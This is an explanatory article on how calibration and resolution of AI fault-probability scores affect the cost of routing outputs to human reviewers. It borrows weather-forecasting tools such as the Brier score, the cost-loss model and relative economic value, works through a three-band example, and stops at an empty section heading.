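# What better calibration is worth when AI outputs are sent to human reviewers

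## The review decision, and what calibration and resolution mean

Deferral is the practice of sending an AI system's output to a human reviewer instead of releasing it automatically. Organisations use it when an AI system produces more than their staff can check. Usually the system, or a second model that monitors it, estimates the probability that each output is wrong. Outputs with a probability above some threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest are released. These probabilities can be too high or too low, and they can also fail to separate bad outputs from good ones. Much of the vocabulary for these two problems comes from meteorologists, who encountered them earlier in rain forecasting.

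In content moderation, people post far too much for manual review, so platforms must choose between trusting a language model and escalating to a human "billions of times per day" (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, *LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026). The paper's system trains a small second model to estimate the probability that the language model's verdict is correct. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the verdict stands; otherwise a moderator reviews it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of AI oversight, used much the same rule. It accepted the AI's rating of an example when the AI's confidence exceeded a threshold, and gave the remaining examples to human raters. A helpdesk with thousands of queries a day and few reviewers may not use a threshold. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a fast way to estimate a language model's uncertainty, describes reviewers who check the least confident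 responses first and so find errors sooner than they would in random order.

Many organisations have no review rule. *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* (Dynamic Business, November 2026) reports on a YouGov survey of Australian workplaces for the software company Figma. Of 200 senior decision-makers at organisations that use generative AI, 78% had seen output rise since adopting it. According to the article, more than a quarter of businesses admit that AI-generated work reaches customers unchecked.

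The cost of checking AI outputs varies widely with the work. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) timed reviewers of 15-second AI-generated product ads. The median review took 2.9 minutes, or 4.1 minutes when the reviewer also had to accept or reject problems that AI judges had flagged. At $20 an hour, that is about $1.00 and $1.40 per ad. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess a model's deliverable, at a cost of $86. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361.

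The other price is that of a fault, an output that is wrong and would cause a loss if it went out unreviewed. (A clumsy sentence that harms nobody is not a fault.) This price is harder to estimate. Bachar and colleagues projected it from the customers a platform would lose through undetected errors, which is a methodical guess. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that their cost analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which matter most in some fields.

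### The running example

An imaginary organisation makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Its AI system produces 10,000 outputs, and a score sorts them into three bands.

| Band | Outputs | True fault rate | Faults | Sound outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 2% | 120 | 5,880 |
| B | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | 2,700 |
| C | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| All | 10,000 | 8.2% | 820 | 9,180 |

The true fault rate of a band is the share of its outputs that someone would find faulty if they checked every one. The 8.2% in the last row is the base rate, the share of all outputs that are faulty. The organisation can see which band an output falls in, but it can't tell whether the output is faulty without reviewing it. Even in band C, six out of ten outputs are sound.

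In the example, one review costs $4 (the review cost, C) and one released fault costs $80 (the loss, L). The cost ratio, α = C/L = 0.05, is the fault probability above which a perfect review saves more than it costs on average. The example first assumes that reviewers catch every fault sent to them, which overstates how well real reviewers perform. A ratio of 0.05 is not standard. Bachar and colleagues used about 0.64, at which an error costs just over one and a half times as much as a review.

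### Calibration

A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 10% of the outputs with a stated fault probability of 10% are faulty. In the example, a calibrated score reports 2% for every output in band A, 10% in band B and 40% in band C. Meteorologists call this property reliability. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines it in its guide to forecast verification as "agreement between forecast probability and mean observed frequency". Calibration is a property of groups of outputs. A single output is either faulty or sound, so it cannot show whether a stated 10% was right.

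The usual summary of how far a score falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). It takes the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each group, drops the sign, and averages the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |pₖ − fₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of outputs in group k, N the number of all outputs, pₖ the stated fault probability and fₖ the fault rate that reviewers would observe. Most real scores take many different values, so evaluators have to form the groups themselves. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a study of error detection in language models, sorts each task's outputs by confidence and cuts them into ten groups of equal size. The three bands of the example serve as ready-made groups. (Papers on language models mostly report confidence, the probability of being right. The fault probability is one minus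 that, and the ECE comes out the same.)

A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which outputs to review. Suppose a score gives all 10,000 outputs the base rate, 8.2%. Exactly 8.2% of them are faulty, so the calibration is perfect and the ECE is zero. But whatever threshold the organisation sets, either every output goes to a reviewer or none does. If its reviewers had time for 1,000 outputs, they would have to pick them at random and could expect to find 82 faults, whereas band C contains 400.

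*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a language model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. The paper also simulates a less extreme case, in which the confidence scores vary and closely track the observed accuracy. The simulated model errs on 25% of questions. Reducing that to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers means also withholding 52% of the correct ones, because right and wrong answers often have similar scores.

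Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives an example in which it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best by forecasting a 0.3 probability of rain every time. Brier adds that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not establish how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories.

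### Resolution and ranking

The base-rate score lacks resolution, which is how far the true fault rates of the groups that a score forms differ from the base rate. Bands with fault rates of 2%, 10% and 40% have resolution, while three bands that all had a fault rate of 8.2% would have none. Resolution doesn't depend on the stated probabilities, so the organisation could call the bands green, amber and red without changing it, as long as it kept them separate.

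Ranking is the order in which a score places outputs, from most to least likely to be faulty. In the example the order is C, B, A, with ties inside each band. The standard measure of a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) equates the AUROC with the older Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic and gives half credit for ties.

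With three bands, we can calculate the AUROC by hand. The 820 faults and 9,180 sound outputs form 7,527,600 pairs. A fault in band C outranks every sound output in A and B, which puts 400 × 8,580 = 3,432,000 pairs in the right order. A fault in band B outranks every sound output in A, which adds 300 × 5,880 = 1,764,000. In another 1,755,600 pairs, the fault and the sound output share a band, and each of these counts as half. The total is 6,073,800, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives an AUROC of 0.807. This is plausible for a current system, since Yona and colleagues surveyed published results for language models on factual questions and found most AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85.

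AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes it as a guide for deployment because uniform overconfidence leaves the AUROC unchanged. Yona and colleagues instead advise people who evaluate remedies for hallucination to put discrimination (the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) ahead of calibration. Part of the disagreement is about how the score is used. Reviewers who work down a queue from the riskiest output use only the order, but when the score is compared with a fixed threshold, inflating it can change the decision.

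Poor calibration is also easier for an organisation to repair than poor resolution. To recalibrate a score, people check a sample of outputs from each score band, and the organisation replaces the stated probability with the fault rate they found. This neither needs nor adds new information about individual outputs. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) reports a typical result for a system that grades the severity of road crashes and defers doubtful records to people. Temperature scaling, a one-parameter adjustment of the system's confidences, cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing any predicted grades.

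Poor resolution is harder to fix. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) argues that if a score has already lost the distinctions that matter, neither changing the threshold nor remapping the score again can recover them, and the next thing to try is richer inputs. Suppose band B is a mixture of safe and risky outputs. Recalibration will still assign 10% to all 3,000 of them, and that figure will still be correct on average.

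### Two miscalibrated models

Suppose the organisation can now choose between two models that sort the outputs into the same three bands, in the same order, but report the wrong probabilities for them. The understating model reports 1% for band A, 4% for band B and 25% for band C. These figures imply 430 faults among the 10,000 outputs, about half the real number. The overstating model reports 4%, 30% and 70%, which implies 1,840 faults, more than twice the real number.

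The ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.039 for the understating model and 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.102 for the overstating model. Errors of this size occur in practice. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) reports that when models predicted their own refusals, the ECE was 0.017 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.095 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both models have since been superseded.

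### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score combines calibration and resolution in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a fault and 0 for a sound output. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. (Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and was twice the modern score.) CAWCR warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to score well without any real skill, so a low score should be interpreted carefully when faults are rare.

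In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation and the formulas:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution term + base-rate uncertainty

- The calibration term is Σ (nₖ / N) × (pₖ − fₖ)², the squared counterpart of the ECE.
- The resolution term is Σ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ − f)², where f is the base rate. It carries a minus sign because resolution improves the score.
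- Base-rate uncertainty is f × (1 − f). It depends on how common faults are and on nothing the score does.

For the understating model, the calibration term is 0.6 × (0.01 − 0.02)² + 0.3 × (0.04 − 0.10)² + 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.40)² = 0.0034. The resolution term is 0.6 × (0.02 − 0.082)² + 0.3 × (0.10 − 0.082)² + 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.082)² = 0.0125. Band C contributes four fifths of the resolution term, though it contains only a tenth of the outputs. Band B contributes almost nothing because its observed rate of 10% is close to the base rate of 8.2%. The uncertainty term is 0.082 × 0.918 = 0.0753, and the Brier score is 0.0034 − 0.0125 + 0.0753 = 0.0662.

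In Siegert's derivation, the uncertainty term is the Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast. The resolution term is how much the recalibrated forecast improves on that score, and the calibration term is how much recalibration would lower the original forecast's score. Palmer (1999), in *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate*, notes that the calibration and resolution terms are both zero for the constant forecast, which restates the earlier point about perfect calibration.

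| Score | Stated for A / B / C | ECE | AUROC | Calibration term | Resolution term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 2% / 10% / 40% | 0 | 0.807 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0628 |
| Understating | 1% / 4% / 25% | 0.039 | 0.807 | 0.0034 | 0.0125 | 0.0662 |
| Overstating | 4% / 30% / 70% | 0.102 | 0.807 | 0.0212 | 0.0125 | 0.0840 |
| Base rate for all | 8.2% / 8.2% / 8.2% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0753 |

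The overstating model has a worse Brier score than the base-rate score, which is the same for every output. But the model ranks the outputs in the same order as the calibrated score does, and recalibrating it would fully recover the calibrated score. The same is true of the understating model.

If the organisation uses both models and can recalibrate only one, it would choose the overstating model if it went by the ECE or the Brier score, since both are much worse for that model. But neither measure depends on whether a model errs upwards or downwards, and neither would change if a review cost $40 or a fault cost $8.

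## The cost-loss model: when a review pays for itself

Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to account for costs in decisions of this kind. It describes someone who must choose whether to protect against bad weather before knowing if it will come, such as a council deciding whether to grit its roads on a cold night. Gritting costs the same whether or not frost forms. Leaving the roads alone costs nothing if the night stays mild, but leads to delays, accidents and injuries if frost forms.

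Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the cost-loss model to a 1922 article on weather warnings by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. In 1952 Jack Thompson published a paper on the shortcomings of forecasts that give only a yes or a no. Glahn (2004) counts that paper among the field's landmarks. Murphy used the model in 1977 to compare yes/no forecasts, probability forecasts and plain base rates. Richardson in 2000 and Wilks in 2001 then developed relative economic value, the measure of a forecast's worth that weather researchers still use.

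*Relative Economic Value (REV)*, a tutorial for scores, a software library for checking forecasts, works through the figures for a stretch of British motorway in the winter of 1995–96. Gritting it for one night cost £20,000, and a frost on the untreated road cost an assumed £160,000. Frost came on 33 of the 77 nights in the record. The forecasters predicted 29 of those frosts, missed four, and raised six false alarms. Gritting every night would have cost £1.54 million and never gritting £5.28 million. Following the forecasts brought the total to £1.34 million, with £700,000 for 35 nights of gritting and £640,000, nearly half, for the four missed frosts. This was £200,000 less than gritting every night.

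### The threshold

An organisation that reviews AI outputs faces the same choice as the council, with faults in place of frost and reviews in place of grit. The model has four cells:

| | Output is faulty | Output is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Review it | C ($4) | C ($4) |
| Release it | L ($80) | 0 |

The two cells in the top row are equal because the organisation pays for the review before it learns which column it is in.

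To find the cheaper action, take all the outputs that have the same fault probability q. Reviewing one of them costs C. Releasing one costs L if it is faulty and nothing if it is sound, which averages out at q × L. Reviewing is therefore cheaper when C < q × L, or, dividing both sides by L, when

q > C/L

The cost ratio α is the cost of a review divided by the loss from releasing a wrong output. In the running example it is $4 / $80 = 0.05. Releasing an output from band A costs 0.02 × $80 = $1.60 on average, which is less than the $4 for a review, so the organisation should release it. The average cost of releasing an output is $8 in band B and $32 in band C, so the organisation should review both. Nine out of ten reviews in band B will find nothing wrong, but reviewing the band still pays for itself because ten reviews cost $40 and prevent one loss of $80.

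Acting only when a fault is more likely than not can waste a good forecast. Richardson gives an example in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, using six-day forecasts of the probability of unusual warmth from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A user with a cost ratio of 0.1 who acted whenever the probability reached 10% got 40% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have brought. If the same user waited for a probability above 50%, the forecasts were worth nothing.

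Real cost ratios in weather tend to be low. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads. The running example's ratio of 0.05 is within this range. Bachar and colleagues used a much higher ratio, 0.64, for content moderation. That ratio would reverse the decision in the running example, because even band C, where 40% of outputs are faulty, would not justify a review.

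### Relative economic value

The threshold settles which outputs to review. How much the score is worth is a separate question, and answering it requires a baseline. Without a score, the organisation would know only the base rate f, here 8.2%, and would have to treat all outputs alike. It could review everything at a cost of C per output, or review nothing at an average cost of f × L per output, and it would choose the cheaper. At the other extreme is perfect foresight, with which it would review exactly the faulty outputs and pay f × C. Relative economic value places the score between the two:

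relative value = (E_base − E_forecast) / (E_base − E_perfect)

where E_base = min(C, f × L), E_perfect = f × C, and E_forecast is what the organisation spends when it uses the score. A value of 1 means that the score is as good as perfect foresight, and 0 means that it is no better than knowing the base rate. For the 10,000 outputs of the example, with a calibrated score, the costs are:

- Never reviewing: 820 faults × $80 = $65,600.
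- Always reviewing: 10,000 reviews × $4 = $40,000.
- Reviewing bands B and C: 4,000 reviews × $4, plus 120 faults from band A × $80, which comes to $25,600.
- Perfect foresight: 820 reviews × $4 = $3,280.

The relative value is (40,000 − 25,600) / (40,000 − 3,280) = 14,400 / 36,720 = 0.39. The score gives 39% of the largest saving that any score could.

The score's estimated value depends heavily on the baseline. An organisation that currently reviews nothing would save $40,000 a batch by reviewing with the score. It could save $25,600 of that by reviewing everything without a score, if it has enough reviewers, so the score itself adds only $14,400.

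The value also depends on how much the organisation using the score pays for a review. The next table keeps the loss at $80 and varies the price of a review. In each row the organisation makes the best use of the bands.

| Review cost | α | Always review | Never review | Best use of the bands | Perfect foresight | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 0.01 | $8,000 | $65,600 | $8,000 (review all) | $656 | 0 |
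| $4.00 | 0.05 | $40,000 | $65,600 | $25,600 (B and C) | $3,280 | 0.39 |
| $6.56 | 0.082 | $65,600 | $65,600 | $35,840 (B and C) | $5,379 | 0.49 |
| $16.00 | 0.20 | $160,000 | $65,600 | $49,600 (C only) | $13,120 | 0.30 |
| $40.00 | 0.50 | $400,000 | $65,600 | $65,600 (none) | $32,800 | 0 |

The value is highest in the middle row, where the cost ratio equals the base rate. Always reviewing and never reviewing cost the same there, so the organisation can't use the base rate to choose between them and benefits most from the score.

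When reviews are very cheap or very expensive, it is hard to beat a blanket policy of reviewing everything or reviewing nothing. If a review costs 80 cents, skipping band A would save $4,800 in reviews but let through $9,600 worth of faults, so it is better to review everything. If a review costs $40, it is better to review nothing, because even in band C a review prevents an average loss of only $32. The score is as accurate in these rows as in the others, but it is worth nothing here because it doesn't change any decision.

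Richardson's formula for the value explains the shape of the curve. Let H be the share of faults that the organisation reviews (the hit rate) and F the share of sound outputs that it reviews (the false alarm rate). For a fixed choice of bands, the formula simplifies differently on the two sides of the base rate:

- If α is below f, relative value = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × f/(1 − f) × (1 − α)/α.
- If α is above f, relative value = H − F × (1 − f)/f × α/(1 − α).

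The first expression rises with α because missed faults count for less as reviews become more expensive, while the second falls because needless reviews count for more. They meet at α = f, where both equal H − F. Reviewing bands B and C catches 700 of the 820 faults (H = 0.854) and includes 3,300 of the 9,180 sound outputs (F = 0.359), so H − F is the 0.49 in the table.

A probability is useful to more people than a yes or a no because each can apply their own threshold. Suppose the organisation's monitor only flagged the outputs in band C instead of reporting all three bands. Reviewing the flagged outputs would beat both blanket policies only for cost ratios between 0.047 and 0.40. If it flagged B and C together, the range would be 0.02 to 0.175. When the monitor reports all three bands, users can choose which bands to review and beat both blanket policies at any cost ratio between 0.02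 and 0.40.

Weather centres have measured the same effect. They get probabilities from ensembles, which are sets of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions. If 5 runs out of 50 produce frost, the probability of frost is 10%. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compares an ensemble of 14 coarse runs with a single detailed run that took about as much computing. One day ahead, the ensemble was worth more to most users, except some with cost ratios between 0.2 and 0.5. From three days ahead, it was worth more to everyone. NOAA points out that part of the single run's disadvantage was avoidable, because a forecaster could use its past record to convert its yes/no forecasts into probabilities.

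The pattern holds for AI forecasts too. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an AI ensemble with Aardvark, an AI system that gives one yes/no answer. One day ahead, Aardvark's forecasts had value for cost ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble's had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89.

### Potential value and realised value

Published value curves need careful reading because many show what a forecast could be worth to a user who already knew the best threshold. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared Google DeepMind's AI ensemble with ECMWF's on a next-day heatwave of a severity seen about once in seven years. At a cost ratio of 0.05, the AI ensemble had 1.9 times the relative economic value of ECMWF's.

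Price and colleagues tried every threshold on the evaluation data and reported the best result for each cost ratio, so a user who acted at a probability of 5% would not necessarily have done 1.9 times as well. They did this to approximate what each ensemble would be worth after ideal recalibration. Researchers call the result potential value. It can never fall below zero, because the thresholds include one at which the user always acts and one at which the user never does. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, also reports the maximum across thresholds.

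Realised value is what users get when they trust the stated probabilities and act at their own cost ratio. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) uses this rule, with each cost ratio as the decision threshold. The tutorial from scores computes potential and realised value for a set of invented frost probabilities. At a cost ratio of 0.3, the potential value is 0.65 and the realised value is 0.51. The difference comes from seven nights when the stated probability of frost was 25% but frost came on four of them. A user with a threshold of 30% didn't grit the road on any of the seven nights, although the actual frequency of 57% would have justified it.

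The organisation in the running example would have the same problem with the understating model, which reports 4% for band B. With a threshold of 5%, it would review only band C, spending $4,000 on reviews and losing $33,600 to the 420 faults in the other two bands, a total of $37,600. The realised value is 0.07. The potential value is still 0.39, because a search through all thresholds would find one, such as 3%, that selects bands B and C. A published curve of potential value would therefore look the same for this model as for a calibrated one.

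Realised value can also be well below zero. If the council in the motorway case had demanded certainty before sending out the gritters, it would never have gritted. That policy has a relative value of −4.25, meaning the council would have lost over four times as much as perfect forecasts could have saved it.

Wilks (2001), in *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, similarly criticizes the ROC curve, the graph from which the AUROC is calculated, for showing potential rather than actual skill.

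There is still a good argument for publishing potential value. Recalibration usually takes little work, and a buyer who intends to recalibrate whichever system they choose should compare the systems as they would perform afterwards. But an organisation that uses the probabilities without recalibrating them needs the realised value. Even an organisation that does recalibrate should assume the published maximum is slightly too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the outcomes. If the test set contains few faults, some of the apparent gain from the best threshold will be luck.

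### Forecast scores and decision costs

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested whether standard accuracy scores predict how well a forecast supports decisions. If they did, nobody would need to do this arithmetic separately for each user. The study used 50-member ensembles for 2021 from each of two systems that forecast up to 15 days ahead: ECMWF's ensemble, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, and ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model that learned from past weather. The researchers simulated users in Europe who trusted the forecasts completely. For every place and day, they calculated the expected cost of each available action, chose the action with the lowest, and recorded what it cost given the weather that followed. The results are therefore realised costs and don't depend on thresholds chosen in hindsight.

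One group of simulated users were growers deciding whether to protect crops from frost. Raeth and Ludwig varied the temperature at which the plants would die, from −4°C to 4°C, and the cost of protecting needlessly relative to that of failing to protect. At 15 days ahead, the AI model and ECMWF's system had similar scores on the usual measures of temperature forecasts, but the AI model led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones.

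For heat protection, the standard scores were again similar, but the AI model's costs were up to 9% lower for forecasts ten days ahead. In the third task, a wind farm had to promise how much power it would deliver, and the costs hardly differed. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that this is because errors at any wind speed are expensive for a wind farm, so a general score is a better guide to its costs. A grower, by contrast, cares about a narrow range of temperatures around the one that kills the plants.

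They also measured something that relative economic value leaves out, namely whether users could have predicted their own costs. Their "cost gap" is the difference between the cost a user expects on the strength of the forecast and the cost the user incurs. The understating model in the running example has a large one. Going by its probabilities, the organisation would expect to lose $4,800 to faults in band A and $9,600 to faults in band B, and to spend $4,000 on reviewing band C. It would budget $18,400 and end up paying $37,600. (Raeth and Ludwig calculate the gap for each forecast separately and then average, so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel.)

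A small cost gap does not guarantee a low cost, however. An organisation that reviewed everything would have a gap of zero because it would know its costs exactly, but it would still spend $40,000. In the wind farm simulations, long-range forecasts were often so uncertain that the best action was to switch off the turbines, which also had a gap of zero because it had a small fixed cost.

The study is good evidence that the ranking of two forecasts can change with the user's costs, but weaker evidence about how much money is typically at stake. The 15% and 11% are the extremes from a grid of tasks, and Raeth and Ludwig made up the cost functions because they could find none that real users had written down. They also had only one year of data and checked each system against a different weather record, which may account for part of the differences. An organisation choosing between two monitoring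 models with similar Brier scores should run both on a sample of its own checked outputs and add up the costs at its own α.

### Where the model stops fitting

The model has only two actions, but most organisations have more. A council can grit only the most exposed roads, for example, and a company can run a cheap automatic check before a human review. Suppose the check costs $1 and catches half of all faults. For an output with fault probability q, the average cost is then $1 plus 0.5 × q × $80. This is less than the cost of release when q is above 2.5%, and less than the cost of a human review when q is below 7.5%. There are now two thresholds instead of one, and the automatic check is the lowest-cost option between them. None of the three bands falls in that range, so the running example doesn't need the check, but a score with finer bands might well put many outputs there.

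Costs in the model are also fixed, but a review that finds a fault usually takes longer because somebody has to correct it. Richardson extends the model to allow a different cost in each of the table's four cells and shows that there is still a threshold, equal to the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of that cost and the saving from acting when the event occurs. If correcting a fault adds $10 to the $4 review, reviewing a faulty output saves $80 − $14 = $66, and the threshold rises from 5% to 4 / (4 + 66) = 5.7%. The extension also covers partial protection, such as a reviewer who misses some faults.

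Variation in the loss matters more. Suppose nine faults in ten cost $10 each and the tenth costs $710. The average is still $80, so if the organisation can't tell in advance which outputs could cause the larger loss, the threshold stays at 5%. If it can tell, perhaps because those outputs mention a dosage or a contract, it should use two thresholds. The threshold would be 40% ($4 / $10) for outputs whose faults cost $10 and about 0.6% ($4 / $710) for those whose faults cost $710, so every band of the more costly kind would go to a reviewer.

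The model also treats losses as additive, so a hundred released faults cost a hundred times as much as one. That is reasonable if the faults reach different customers who each ask for a refund, but not if they all reach one customer who tolerates two and leaves after the third. The assumption also fails when faults make one another worse, as when a freeze coincides with a power cut (an example from scores).

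The rule minimises the average cost, so it treats paying $4 for certain as equivalent to a 5% chance of losing $80. That is reasonable over 10,000 outputs with losses of this size, because good and bad luck largely even out, but less so when one fault could bankrupt the company. Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is to the person deciding. Someone who gives a large loss more weight than its dollar amount will act at a lower probability than C/L, and Richardson thinks most users are probably like this. The rest of the model still applies with the new threshold.

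In practice, the hardest part may be finding out the cost of a review (C) and the loss from a fault (L). According to scores, real figures are almost non-existent, partly because they are commercially or politically sensitive. But a rough figure is often enough. With a calibrated score and a $4 review, reviewing bands B and C is the cheapest policy for any loss between $40 and $200 per fault. The organisation in the example put its loss at $80, and this policy would still be the cheapest if the true loss were half or double that.

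## What a calibration error costs

The organisation in the running example spends $37,600 a batch if it trusts the understating model's stated probabilities, and $25,600 if it recalibrates them first. The $12,000 difference is the calibration regret, the extra cost of acting on the stated probabilities instead of the recalibrated ones. The overstating model has zero calibration regret, even though its calibration error is much larger (an ECE of 0.102 against 0.039).

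### Opposite sides of the threshold

A group of outputs has a stated fault probability p and a true fault rate c. The organisation reviews the group if p is above the cost ratio α. With recalibrated probabilities, it would review the group if c is above α. When p and c are both above or both below α, the decision is the same, so the error in p adds no cost.

If p is below α and c is above it, the organisation releases outputs that it should review. It pays c × L per output on average instead of C. Since C = α × L, the extra cost is L × (c − α). If p is above α and c is below it, the organisation reviews outputs that it should release, and pays L × (α − c) too much. One formula covers both mistakes:

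calibration regret per output = L × |c − α| if p and c lie on opposite sides of α, and 0 otherwise

The table applies it to the two models at α = 0.05.

| Band | True rate | Understating model states | Regret | Overstating model states | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 0 | 4% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 4% | $12,000 | 30% | 0 |
| C | 40% | 25% | 0 | 70% | 0 |

The stated and true rates fall on opposite sides of 5% only in band B of the understating model, where each of the 3,000 outputs costs an extra $80 × (0.10 − 0.05) = $4. The overstating model's stated rate for band B is 30%, three times the true rate of 10%, but the band should be reviewed at either rate. Recalibrating this model would therefore improve only the budget forecast. An organisation using its probabilities would expect to spend $35,200 but would actually spend $25,600.

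An error in p matters only if it moves p across the threshold, whatever the size of the error. The regret would still be $12,000 if the understating model's p for band B were 0.1%, but it would be zero if that p were 5.1%.

A small change in the cost of a review can therefore reverse the result. Suppose a review costs $3 instead of $4, so the threshold α falls to 0.0375. The understating model's 4% for band B is now above the threshold, and that model's regret disappears. But the overstating model's 4% for band A is also above the threshold, so the organisation reviews 6,000 outputs of which only 2% are faulty. Those reviews cost $18,000 and prevent $9,600 of losses, so the regret is $8,400.

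*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula for any choice between two actions. If all four outcomes have different costs, the formula replaces L with the cost of a needless review plus the net saving from a needed one. In the earlier case where correcting a fault adds $10, that sum is $70 and the threshold is 5.7%, so the understating model's regret in band B falls from $4 to $3 per output. The paper also proves that no policy based only on the score can do better than recalibrating it and reviewing every output whose recalibrated score is above α.

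### A ceiling from the ECE

To apply the formula, the organisation needs the true fault rate of each group. Someone who knows only a model's ECE can still work out the most that its calibration error could cost. When p and c lie on opposite sides of α, α is somewhere between them, so the distance from c to α is at most the distance from c to p. Multiplying by L and averaging over all outputs gives

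calibration regret per output ≤ L × ECE

For the understating model, the ceiling is $80 × 0.039 = $3.12 per output, or $31,200 a batch, while the actual regret is $12,000. For the overstating model, the ceiling is $81,600 a batch, more than the $65,600 the organisation would lose by reviewing nothing.

A low ceiling can therefore rule out recalibration on financial grounds, while a high one is only weak evidence that it's worthwhile. If a score has an ECE of 0.005, better calibration can save at most 40 cents per output, or $4,000 a batch. A recalibration project that costs $5,000 a batch could not pay for itself through better review decisions, whatever the review cost C. An organisation can apply this test before it has decided who will do the reviewing.

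The ECE in the formula must be computed from groups in which every output has the same stated probability. Published figures usually come from about ten broad groups, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a group. If a model understates the probability by five points for half of a group and overstates it by five for the other half, the group shows no error. A published ECE can therefore be too low for the ceiling to hold. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. The user rounds each probability to its group's value before acting on it, so that decisions don't depend on differences within a group that the ECE doesn't measure.

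### The average over all cost ratios

The Brier score also has a meaning in money, but it is an average over many imaginary users. Keep the loss at $80 and let the price of a review vary, so that α takes every value from 0 to 1. For one group of outputs, the regret is zero until α enters the gap between p and c. Within the gap it is L × |c − α|, which shrinks in a straight line from L × |c − p|, when α is next to p, to zero when α reaches c. The area under that line is a triangle of size L × (c − p)² / 2. Adding up the groups, each weighted by its share of the outputs, gives

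average calibration regret per output = L × (calibration term of the Brier score) / 2

The calibration terms are 0.00339 for the understating model and 0.02124 for the overstating one. The average regrets are $1,356 and $8,496 a batch.

This is the calibration part of an older result, which Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, credit to Murphy in 1969. If users' cost ratios are spread evenly, the overall value of a forecast equals its Brier skill score, which is the improvement on the base-rate forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Other scores correspond to other mixtures of users. According to Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, the Brier score weights all cost ratios equally, while the logarithmic score, a common training target for AI models, weights a cost ratio α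 by 1/(α(1 − α)), so users with cost ratios near 0 and 1 count most. On the logarithmic score, the overstating model's calibration error is about 3.2 times that of the understating model, instead of 6.3 times.

An even spread is an odd assumption for reviews. It means that for half of all users a review costs more than 50% of what a fault costs. The weather estimates that Richardson collected all lay between 0.01 and 0.125. Averaging over cost ratios from 0 to 0.125 instead reverses the order of the two models:

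| Per batch of 10,000, with L = $80 | Understating | Overstating |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, L × ECE | $31,200 | $81,600 |
| Average regret, α from 0 to 1 | $1,356 | $8,496 |
| Average regret, α from 0 to 0.125 | $3,648 | $1,368 |
| Regret at α = 0.0375 ($3 review) | $0 | $8,400 |
| Regret at α = 0.05 ($4 review) | $12,000 | $0 |

Most of the overstating model's error lies between 10% and 30% in band B and between 40% and 70% in band C, and few organisations set their threshold in those ranges. So an organisation that pays $4 for a review and can recalibrate only one of the two models should recalibrate the understating one, even though the overstating one has the worse ECE and Brier score.

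### Moving the threshold instead

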